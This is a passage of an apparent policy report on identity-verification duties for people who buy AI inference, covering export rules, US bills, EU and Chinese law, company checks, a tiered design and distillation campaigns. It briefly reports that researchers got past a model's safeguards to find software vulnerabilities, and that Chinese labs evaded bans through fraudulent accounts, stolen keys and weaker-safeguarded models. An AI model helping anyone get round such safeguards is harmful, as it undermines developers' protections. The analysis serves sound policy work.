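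It is unclear whether the 12,000,000 applies to each covered company or to all of a data centre's covered companies combined. BIS sometimes refers to computing provided to "an entity" and sometimes to "companies". The two law firms also differ. Wiley writes of significant computing power provided to an entity, while Morrison Foerster writes of an aggregate provided to companies, though "aggregate" could just mean that BIS adds up the chips.

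Suppose a host has 40 Chinese-owned customers, each using 20 H100s continuously. If BIS counts each customer separately, all are far below the threshold and the host needs no licence, but if it counts them together, they use 800 chips and the host needs a licence.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. This would make most sense if BIS adds together the chips used by different customers, as a cautious operator would assume. Counting each customer separately fits the rule's purpose somewhat better, since 40 unrelated firms with 20 chips each cannot train a large model together unless somebody coordinates them. But it would also give companies a reason to split their purchases among several subsidiaries, so BIS would probably want to combine at least the purchases of subsidiaries with the same parent.

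The answer largely determines how many customers a host must identify. With a per-customer count, the host could ignore all but the few who buy on an enormous scale, and it probably has contracts with those already. With a combined count, even the smallest business customer adds to the total, so the host would need to know where each one and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

BIS also adds up computing across "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. Inference hosts often run this way. If a host has 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Finland, and its software sends each prompt to the less busy site, the two sites probably count as linked data centres with 800 chips. A model router also spreads work over many data centres, but they belong to competing hosts that do not share machines or copy each other's data, so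 it would be hard to call them a unified whole.

### Who has to be identified and who falls outside

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. The 2024 proposal listed names, addresses and payment details to collect, but BIS's summary of this duty has no such list. A data centre mainly has to find out where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer.

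The inquiry is wider than the licence requirement. If an investor in Shanghai owns 30 percent of a company in Lisbon, the data centre has to look into the investor, even though the Lisbon company is probably not covered, because a minority shareholder is not normally a parent. The Lisbon company would be covered if a Shanghai company owned all of it. The Shanghai office of a Portuguese company is not covered. A customer's location is therefore a bad test of whether it is covered, and a host could not comply just by blocking Chinese internet addresses.

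Individuals do not seem to be covered, since a person does not have a headquarters. A programmer in Beijing who pays for tokens with her own card is therefore not a covered company. A Beijing university is a harder case because it is an entity with a headquarters, which fits one of BIS's descriptions, but it is not a company. A Chinese firm could exploit the gap for individuals by having its employees buy tokens in their own names, though a host that noticed hundreds of heavy users with the same employer would have trouble claiming ignorance.

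Chips that stay in the United States are probably outside the rule too. The licence is for exporting or re-exporting chips, or transferring them within a foreign country, and a seller who ships chips from California to Texas does none of these. BIS also describes its target as computing power "located in foreign data centers". An American host with its machines in Texas could therefore sell a Chinese company any number of tokens without a licence under this section, unless BIS interprets its reference to data centres "wherever located" to include those in the United States.

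The chain of sellers causes the same difficulty under the remote access rule as under the 2024 proposal, but the two assign responsibility differently. Suppose a Shanghai company buys tokens from a router, which buys them from a Singaporean host, which rents its chips from a data centre in Malaysia. The 2024 proposal's duty to identify customers would probably stop at the host. The remote access rule also makes the data centre responsible for indirect access, so it must look beyond the host. Yet neither the data centre nor the host can see who the router's customers are.

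The data centre needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. It could ask the host to promise in the contract that covered companies will stay below the threshold, and the host could ask the router for the same promise. Such promises are easy to get, but they provide little assurance if the router knows its customers only by their email addresses and card numbers.

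## Other laws, bills and company policies that identify AI users

None of the American bills that would make computing companies identify their customers would cover an ordinary buyer of tokens. Chinese law covers such buyers if the service is open to the public in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic identify some of their users, although no law requires it. A US government order also made access to two of Anthropic's models depend on the user's nationality for 18 days in June 2026.

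### California's duty on computing clusters

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dealt mainly with developers of very large models, but one section placed a duty on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill's definition of that term was similar to the one in President Biden's 2023 order and used the same threshold of 10^20 operations per second. That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers, or about 66 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

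The operator would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a "covered model", one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have had to collect the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep its records for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request.

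Americans would have had to identify themselves too, since the bill did not distinguish between foreign and domestic customers. Otherwise it was milder than the 2024 proposal. It did not mention beneficial owners, and an operator could accept a company's general contact details in place of a named person's. The operator had to validate the information only if the customer came back for that much computing again. Fines were up to $50,000 for a first violation and higher for later ones.

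The identification requirement depended on the amount of computing, whatever the customer used it for. An inference host that rented 60,000 chips for three months would have had to identify itself even if it never trained anything. The bill would also have required operators to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using "to train or operate models", which includes inference. But the people who bought the host's tokens would have stayed anonymous. At the lowest price for DeepSeek V4 Flash, using 10^26 operations would have cost one of these buyers about $190 million. A lower threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, might have reduced that to nearly $60 million.

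Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The requirement that cluster operators identify customers was not his main objection, but later state bills dropped it. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes a shift towards transparency, in which California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill would have developers publish their safety protocols. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such documents. These protocols cover how a developer manages its models' risks, and a developer can publish one without knowing who its users are.

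### Federal bills with an identification clause

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to write KYC standards for IaaS providers and companies that sell advanced chips. Both would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, IP address and beneficial owners, and record where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to report customers who might endanger national security. The KYC duty had no computing threshold, so it would have covered even a foreigner who rented one small server.

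The bill would not have covered a buyer of tokens. It repeated the 2024 proposal's condition that the customer can run software "that is not predefined", but left out the sentence on managed products, which the wider reading of that proposal largely relies on. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar brought a shorter bill to the U.S. Congress (2026), with a text dated 11 January. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* reported that it had no title or number yet. Commerce would have 180 days to issue rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would have to send the verification of any customer with links to a "specified foreign entity" to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The bill takes that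 term from tax law, where it mainly covers governments, companies and people connected with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Commerce would also have to ban customers in this category who used the service for cyberattacks.

The 2024 proposal would have left customer records with the provider until an investigator asked for them, so automatic disclosure is a significant change. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer), current law generally prohibits companies from giving the government their customers' content or records, which makes reporting suspicions legally risky.

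The bill's stated purpose is to find out whether foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres, but the duty does not depend on training. A foreign customer who rents a server for inference would also have to prove who they are. The bill's text covers customers of IaaS products, although in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*, Moolenaar speaks of cloud platforms verifying the identity of their "users", which might suggest that it covers anyone who sends a prompt. The bill defines IaaS only as "infrastructure as a service", so Commerce would have to supply a fuller definition. It would not be bound to the wording of the 2021 executive order, as BIS was, and could probably include borderline products such as dedicated endpoints. Inference sold by the token would be harder to include, because the industry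 has long used "IaaS" to mean something else.

### A bill about inference that leaves identification to the government

One federal bill directly concerns people who buy inference. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in April, in response to foreign companies that use answers from American closed models for distillation. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

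The bill does not require any company to check its customers. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the government would assess these attacks and publish a list of the attackers. It could also impose sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American exports. The bill applies when there is a pattern of misuse, and it covers only closed models. The limit to closed models fits the bill's purpose, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

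A list of attackers is of limited use to a seller that does not know its customers' names, but sanctions would still create pressure to learn them. An American company generally may not provide services to someone the Treasury has blocked, and it can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was. This already applies to inference hosts. Unlike banking law, which prescribes how banks must identify customers, sanctions law sets no identification procedure for hosts, so each host decides how much checking the risk justifies.

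### The late-2026 proposals

The three major federal AI bills of late 2026 are about developers and their models. None of their main provisions would make a developer, host or router identify its users.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a risk-based national framework for developing and deploying advanced AI. Large developers would have to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures but generally left states their authority over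 how people deploy and use AI. So a state could probably still have required hosts to identify their customers.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The news site Transformer compared it with two others in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

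A regulator that can block a model could perhaps approve it on condition that the developer checks its customers. This would work for a closed model but would be close to meaningless for an open-weight one, because the developer has no customers to check once others have the weights.

### When the government restricted a hosted model by nationality

The US government has already used export controls to restrict who may buy inference from particular models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

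The order was stricter than the 2024 proposal. The proposal would have treated the Japanese student in Boston as a US person, but the order excluded him. Checking an IP address or an American billing address would not have been enough to comply with the order, and even a driver's licence generally does not show citizenship.

The restriction also affected companies that had built Claude into their own products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses with international employees to find every coding tool or sales platform that could call the two models, and to prepare to block it or reroute its requests. It also suggested keeping records of when access stopped. An employer usually knows its employees' nationalities, but an app with a million anonymous users would have had no record of theirs.

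For a buyer of open-weight models, the episode matters mostly as a precedent. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use a program over the internet was not an export of the program, but the government applied export controls to that kind of use. The order named only two closed models from one company. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has published the weights of earlier models in the series, and a foreign national could have kept buying tokens for those models throughout the episode.

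### Europe's AI Act and China's real-name rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "providers", who develop AI or put it on the market, and some on "deployers", who use it in their work. People who use AI privately are not deployers. A company in Lisbon that buys inference to screen job applicants is a deployer of a high-risk system, so it must arrange human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public authorities must also register such uses in an EU database. The Act regulates some buyers of inference, but it does not require sellers to identify them.

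The developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but this duty does not cover a company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model unchanged. A voluntary code of practice for these developers mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one measure they could choose.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that provide internet access, telephone service, messaging or a place to publish to obtain each user's real identity and refuse service to anyone who won't give it. The internet regulator extended this requirement to AI with rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023. The term includes programs that write text or hold a conversation, as well as those that make pictures and voices. Providers must verify users by mobile number, identity card number, business registration code or a state online identity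 service, and may not let unverified users publish.

The April 2023 draft of the regulator's measures on generative AI repeated the real-identity requirement, but the final text, in force since August 2023, omits it. This probably makes little difference, because the deep synthesis rules still apply. The measures expressly include services that a company offers through an API, so they reach customers who only buy tokens. They exclude companies that do not serve the public in mainland China. The Chinese rules therefore do not cover a person in Lisbon who buys DeepSeek V4 Flash from DigitalOcean, although the model is Chinese.

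A service in China can check a customer's identity quickly by texting a code to the customer's phone. Chinese telephone companies register SIM cards under their owners' real names, so the code links the account to a person without the service seeing any document. The service may know only the phone number, but the police can get the name from the telephone company. The United States has no general requirement to register SIM cards this way, and many Americans can buy a prepaid one without showing identification.

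China also assigns responsibility differently along the chain of sellers. Its deep synthesis rules distinguish the company that offers a service from the company that supplies the underlying technology, and require the first to identify users. If a firm in Hangzhou builds a language-learning app on another company's tokens, it must identify the learners. The company that deals with users is usually the only one able to ask who they are. American proposals start instead with the company that controls the machines, and users become harder to identify with each reseller in between.

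### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that API customers who verified with a government-issued identity document got access to advanced models and extra features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and a product may require either or both. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name and address, its activities or intended use, and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. For the identity check, an individual photographs a physical document and may have to take a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation.

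A customer who fails the check can keep using whatever they already had, so it controls access to particular models and features, not to tokens in general. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company also occasionally asks for identification to confirm that users may use its services at all, and that it makes no exceptions.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, goes further, because a user's identity changes what the model will do. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit for a published vulnerability when an ordinary user asks, but writes it for a verified defender. It still refuses if the defender asks it to run the exploit against a live website. Another version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, does that too, for a small group who have passed stronger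 checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

Individual applicants must show a government identity document and pass a KYC check. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a digital key that stays on a physical device, or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The 2024 proposal has no similar requirement. The passkey gives some assurance that the person who passed the check at sign-up is still the one using the account.

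Anthropic asks for similar documents but on different occasions. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. A representative of an organisation must give its registration number and their own identity document. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there when necessary, for instance to decide an appeal. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June 2026 that a change to the privacy policy concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned.

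Anthropic also excludes customers by ownership. In September 2025 it barred organisations controlled by companies from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the organisations themselves operate. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The ban includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A Lisbon start-up with a 30 percent shareholder in Shanghai could normally still use Anthropic's services, although the 2024 proposal would have required a provider to identify that shareholder. The announcement gives no procedure for finding out who owns a customer.

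Users can find it hard to tell which rule they have broken. In October 2026, several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that the company had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

### What hosts and routers ask for

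Sellers of open-weight models can operate with much less identifying information about their customers. OpenRouter's steps for getting started do not include an identity check. An investigator could use bank records to trace a customer who pays by card, but a customer who pays in the cryptocurrency USDC may leave little more than an email address and a wallet address. DigitalOcean's prepayment requirement does not establish who the customer is either.

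Hosts have weaker reasons to ask for more. OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep competitors from copying their models, but a company hosting DeepSeek's models has no secret to protect. A host also cannot easily copy OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which relies on a model that refuses ordinary users and gives verified users fuller answers. The host could put its own filter in front of an open-weight model and lift it for verified customers, but a customer who disliked the filter could buy the same model elsewhere.

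### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who identifies | Whom | Trigger | Is buying inference enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Operators of very large computing clusters | Any customer, American or foreign | Using enough computing to train a covered model | No, except perhaps at tens of millions of dollars |
| Romney bill (lapsed 2025) | IaaS providers and chip sellers | Foreign customers | Any transaction | No |
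| Gottheimer–Moolenaar bill (2026, not law) | American IaaS providers | Foreign customers | Being a customer | Probably not. Commerce would define IaaS. |
| AI Model Theft bill (2026, not law) | The government | Foreign parties that copy closed American models | A pattern of extraction | Only if the buyer uses the answers to copy a closed model |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills (2026, not law) | Nobody, under their main provisions | – | – | No |
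| Export order on two Claude models (12–30 June 2026) | Anthropic | Foreign nationals | Any use of either model | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, as far as buyers of inference are concerned | – | – | No |
| Chinese real-name rules | The company that offers the service | Users in mainland China | Using a public AI service | Yes |
| OpenAI's verification | OpenAI | Organisations and individuals | Asking for certain models or features, or a compliance check | For some models |
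| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Security researchers and teams | Asking for fewer refusals | No. Ordinary access remains open. |
| Anthropic's checks | Anthropic, through Persona | Selected users and organisations | Certain capabilities, flagged accounts or routine checks | Sometimes |
| OpenRouter's sign-up | OpenRouter, with no identity check among its steps | Account holders | Opening an account | An account and credits are enough to buy |

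## How an identification duty for inference could work and what it would catch

Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked out the details of an identification duty for inference. Anyone designing the duty would therefore have to borrow from banking, the rules on renting chips, and the checks AI companies already make. They would have to decide who checks customers, what triggers a check, and how much proof a customer must give.

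### Who would do the checking

The host is the obvious candidate for the identification duty, because it runs the model and can cut a customer off at once. But if the duty fell on hosts alone, their records would list only OpenRouter, not its ten million customers.

The simplest solution is to give the duty to whichever company sells to the customer directly, much as the Chinese rules do. Hosts and routers would each check their own direct customers. A host could rely on a router's checks if the router certified them every year, as banks may rely on other regulated institutions.

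This rule needs a limit. An app that corrects French homework also sells a model's output, and few people would want to prove their identity to use it. The duty could extend only as far as companies that sell general access, where the customer gets a key and can send any prompt. Chat apps are hard to classify because they are finished products, but users can still ask them for almost anything.

Payment companies could do part of the identification. A host could accept a successful card payment as a basic check at almost no cost, because a bank has usually identified the cardholder already. However, the bank sees only the amount and the merchant, so it cannot connect a name to a prompt. It also has no role when the customer uses a free allowance or pays in cryptocurrency.

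*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes identity checks on buyers of chips and computing power, as part of a plan to let governments halt dangerous training runs. These checks make sense for training, because the customer who rents the machines normally trains the model. For inference, they would identify only whoever hosts the model.

The cloud company could still require the host, by contract, to check its own customers. This might be the most practical way to reach a foreign host that rents American machines. Large platforms already add their own conditions to the use of other companies' models. Ansari notes that Google logs prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain Claude models through its cloud, regardless of Anthropic's own practice.

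### What would trigger a check

Checking every account is the simplest rule, and customers couldn't avoid it by staying under a threshold. But it would burden millions of people who spend very little. At DigitalOcean's price for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average OpenRouter customer would spend less than $10 a month, so even a low spending threshold would exempt most of them.

But harm does not depend much on spending. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. In two weeks, the personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. At 1,000 tokens per message, that traffic would cost between $330 and $660 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In another case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged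 thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Five thousand exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would cost at most $2.80 on V4 Flash.

A spending threshold would therefore be more useful against large operations than against one person with a few dangerous questions, though it might miss some large operations too. It would also let a customer buy many times more tokens from V4 Flash than from V4 Pro before reaching the threshold, because V4 Pro costs more per token.

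A threshold measured in tokens would avoid that problem but would rely on the seller's count, and Wu and colleagues found inflated counts at some relays. Either threshold would need regular revision. Ansari points out that banking regulators adjust their reporting thresholds over time, and that a threshold based on computing power goes out of date as models need less computing power to do the same work.

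A third possibility is to require checks only for models that are good at dangerous tasks, as OpenAI does for some of its own. A regulator would then have to test each new open-weight model, and probably the altered versions that other people publish. Customers might also switch to a less capable model that doesn't require a check. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's because it judged their safeguards weaker. A passport requirement could easily have the same effect, although the safeguards in that case were not identity checks.

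Finally, signs of abuse could trigger the check. When Anthropic detects unauthorised resale, or use from a country it does not serve, it can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers avoid the check this way, but the seller has to monitor traffic and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a host has a million accounts and 100 are abusive. A detector that catches 90 percent of the abusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 abusers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Asking those customers for a document would inconvenience them, but it is much better than banning them.

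### How much proof to ask for

A card payment shows that someone could use a card. A document check links the account to a named person or a registered company, and an ownership check is meant to identify who controls that company.

The ownership check matters because a company with genuine papers can still hide the real customer. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese report that relays the Financial Times, OpenAI and Google have confirmed selling AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent registered in Singapore. The sales are legal, and OpenAI says it allows some Chinese-owned companies to buy from permitted countries. A seller that checked only registration papers would record a Singaporean customer. In a less open case, Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company with no obvious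 links to its parent.

Even a thorough check establishes only who opened the account. Anthropic found that attackers stole an AI key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone tracing those requests by account would have reached the victim first. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour.

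### One rule, three customers

Suppose a rule combined these options in three levels, with dollar amounts chosen for illustration:

- **Up to $500 a month:** a payment method in the customer's name and a confirmed telephone number.
- **From $500 to $10,000 a month:** an identity document, or a company's registration and the name of a responsible person.
- **Above $10,000 a month, or any resale of general access:** the beneficial owners and the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters as well.

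Signs of abuse would move an account to the second or third level, regardless of how much it spends. The company that sells to the customer would be responsible for identifying the customer.

A student who deposits $5 and uses V4 Flash can buy nearly 18 million output tokens, or about 13 million words, without showing an identity document. If she studies microbiology, her questions might set off the host's detector, and she would have to send in her student card and passport or lose the account. Someone planning harm could spend the same $5, ask questions that the detector does not recognise, and remain at the first level. The host would have their telephone number and a payment record, which would help the police start an investigation but would not prevent the misuse.

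A start-up in Lisbon that spends $50,000 a month falls in the top level. Judging by what that money would rent, it uses about as much computing as 16 H100s running all the time, or about 2 percent of the threshold in the remote access rule. Its registration papers show a Portuguese company, but the ownership check might show that 40 percent of it belongs to a Singapore holding company owned by an investor in Shenzhen. Nothing in the example would forbid the sale, but the host would know whom to ask about if the start-up's use became suspicious.

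The host would still not know the start-up's own customers. If the start-up sells a finished app, the rule could require it to give each user a stable label and to block a user when the host reports abuse. If the start-up resells general access, it would have to identify its customers itself. The start-up could avoid the top level by spending $5,000 at each of ten hosts. A router that handled all ten accounts would see the total, but the hosts would see it only if they shared customer data.

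The hardest customer is a software agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Suppose the owner of an online shop opens an account in her own name and gives the key to an agent that answers customers, adjusts prices and spends $200 a month on tokens. She has passed the first-level check, but she does not see most of the requests. The rule should have providers ask which person or company is responsible for the software. Asking whether software uses the account would be pointless, because software sends nearly all requests made with a key.

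Her name is useful if the agent misbehaves, since the host can contact someone able to stop it, but much less useful if she lent her name to a stranger or an attacker has taken control of the agent. A passkey of the kind OpenAI requires for its cybersecurity programme shows that the right person logged in, but not that she wanted what the agent did hours later. The host could periodically ask her to confirm that she still controls the agent.

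A better solution might be for an agent to attach to each request a record of who authorised it to do what. Ansari considered such a mechanism, "intent-verified delegation chains", but left it out of his study because it had at most one academic source and none of the companies he examined offered it. For now, a rule can require that every account belong to a person or company, but it can do little to verify that the account holder is behind a particular request.

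### Ansari's study of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's study is the most systematic attempt so far to assess controls at the inference stage. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring use, seven for verifying what a system did, and seven for enforcing limits. Ansari compared academic proposals with documentation, as of May 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. He rated each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen of the twenty got the top rating, which means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology.

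A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. On the other two, the second rater was one step more cautious. This is reasonable agreement for a small sample.

One of the fifteen is "authenticated account identity and request tracing". The provider verifies who the customer is, keeps logs that it can link to that customer, and lets regulators or auditors see them under set procedures. Ansari says this is not full regulatory KYC, so the rating does not show that providers could find the beneficial owners of every customer. The rating is also based on four very large companies, and a small host that competes on price may have nothing comparable to Google's audit logs.

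Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would stop four kinds of adversary (the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains the model), each with low, medium or high capability. He rated account identity adequate against users and companies running models if their capability was low, partly effective if it was medium, and inadequate if it was high, as with intelligence services. Account identity did not apply to developers or people who retrain models.

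Some other mechanisms work better against capable users. Ansari rates token metering as adequate against users at every level, presumably because a spy with a false passport still has to use the provider's machines, where usage is metered. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are rated adequate against the least capable users, but only three against the most capable. None is rated adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines. Seventeen are rated inadequate because they depend on a platform that such a state doesn't need.

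These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the second rater did not check the part about adversaries. They are still plausible, and they suggest a government should not adopt an identification duty mainly to stop foreign intelligence services. Ansari sees identification as a main tool for domestic regulators and cloud marketplaces, and a supporting one elsewhere.

### Whether bans would last

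If a seller knows a customer only by an email address, the customer can return after a ban by using another address. A seller that verifies identities and allows one account per person can ban the person. This may be the strongest practical argument for identification, and the reports on copying closed models show how badly bans can work without it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. One resale network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic had detected campaigns by seven Chinese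 laboratories since its February report. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, a period that overlaps with the one in the letter.

| Campaign against Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | – |
| Alibaba, as described in June | 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | 26 |
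| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June | 273 | Over 3 million | About 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 13 |

The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. But other companies have described similar activity. Lawfare notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complained in February of coordinated copying, and Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee how DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions.

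The last column shows why a per-account threshold can fail. An account that makes six or 13 requests a day looks like an ordinary light user, and at open-weight model prices it would probably stay within the first level of the example above. Anthropic usually noticed the campaigns because many accounts behaved alike, not because any single account was large. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

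The reports mainly show that an email address and a payment card are weak protection, because the operators relied on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. They do not show that identity checks fail, since Anthropic asks only some users for documents. Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Larger campaigns followed later in the year, though they might have been even larger without this change.

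A document check for every account would make 25,000 accounts much harder to obtain, because each would need a different person's identity and each ban would use up an identity. The check would be less effective against Zhipu's method, which needed only 273 accounts. A large company could find that many willing people on its own staff, although their names might then lead investigators back to the company.

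Someone who misuses an open-weight model usually needs far fewer accounts than these laboratories did, and has many hosts to choose from. A ban by one host would accomplish little if another host accepted the same customer. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about copying campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft. Hosts of open-weight models would need a similar arrangement to stop banned customers from simply switching hosts.

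### Tracing, deterrence and the record of the banks

Investigators can sometimes find the user without an identity document. Anthropic used technical details of requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. A verified name would help most when those details don't identify the user, or when the police already have a suspect and want to know which AI services that person used.

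Knowing a customer's name is of limited use if nobody kept their prompts. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its logs for 90. An investigator who started six months after the prompts were sent might learn who the customer was but not what they had asked.

Deterrence is harder to measure. Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, and most assessments of the results are discouraging. The journal article *Anti-money laundering* (2020) found that anti-money laundering policies had less than a 0.1 percent effect on criminal finances, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. The Basel Institute on Governance (2024) reports that countries' systems were 28 percent effective by the Financial Action Task Force's measure, down from 30 percent in 2021. Countries were getting better at adopting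 the required rules, but they scored only 20 percent for investigating, prosecuting and punishing financial crime.

F&D Magazine's *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), a review of a book by the journalist Oliver Bullough, likewise concludes that governments have not meaningfully reduced money laundering. It puts illicit finance at roughly 2 to 5 percent of the world economy, about the same as long-standing estimates. These estimates are very rough. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate of $800 billion to $2 trillion laundered a year. Both ranges could be right only if the world economy were about $40 trillion, which is less than half its actual size.

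These studies assess a whole system of checks, reports, investigations and trials, not identity checks alone. Measuring the money recovered from criminals also leaves out crimes that were deterred because a bank would have known the culprit's name. Money launderers have a strong reason to get past the check, while a bored teenager who wants help writing a computer virus might give up when a host asks for a passport. I expect deterrence to work best on people like the teenager, who are also the users against whom Ansari rates identification as adequate.

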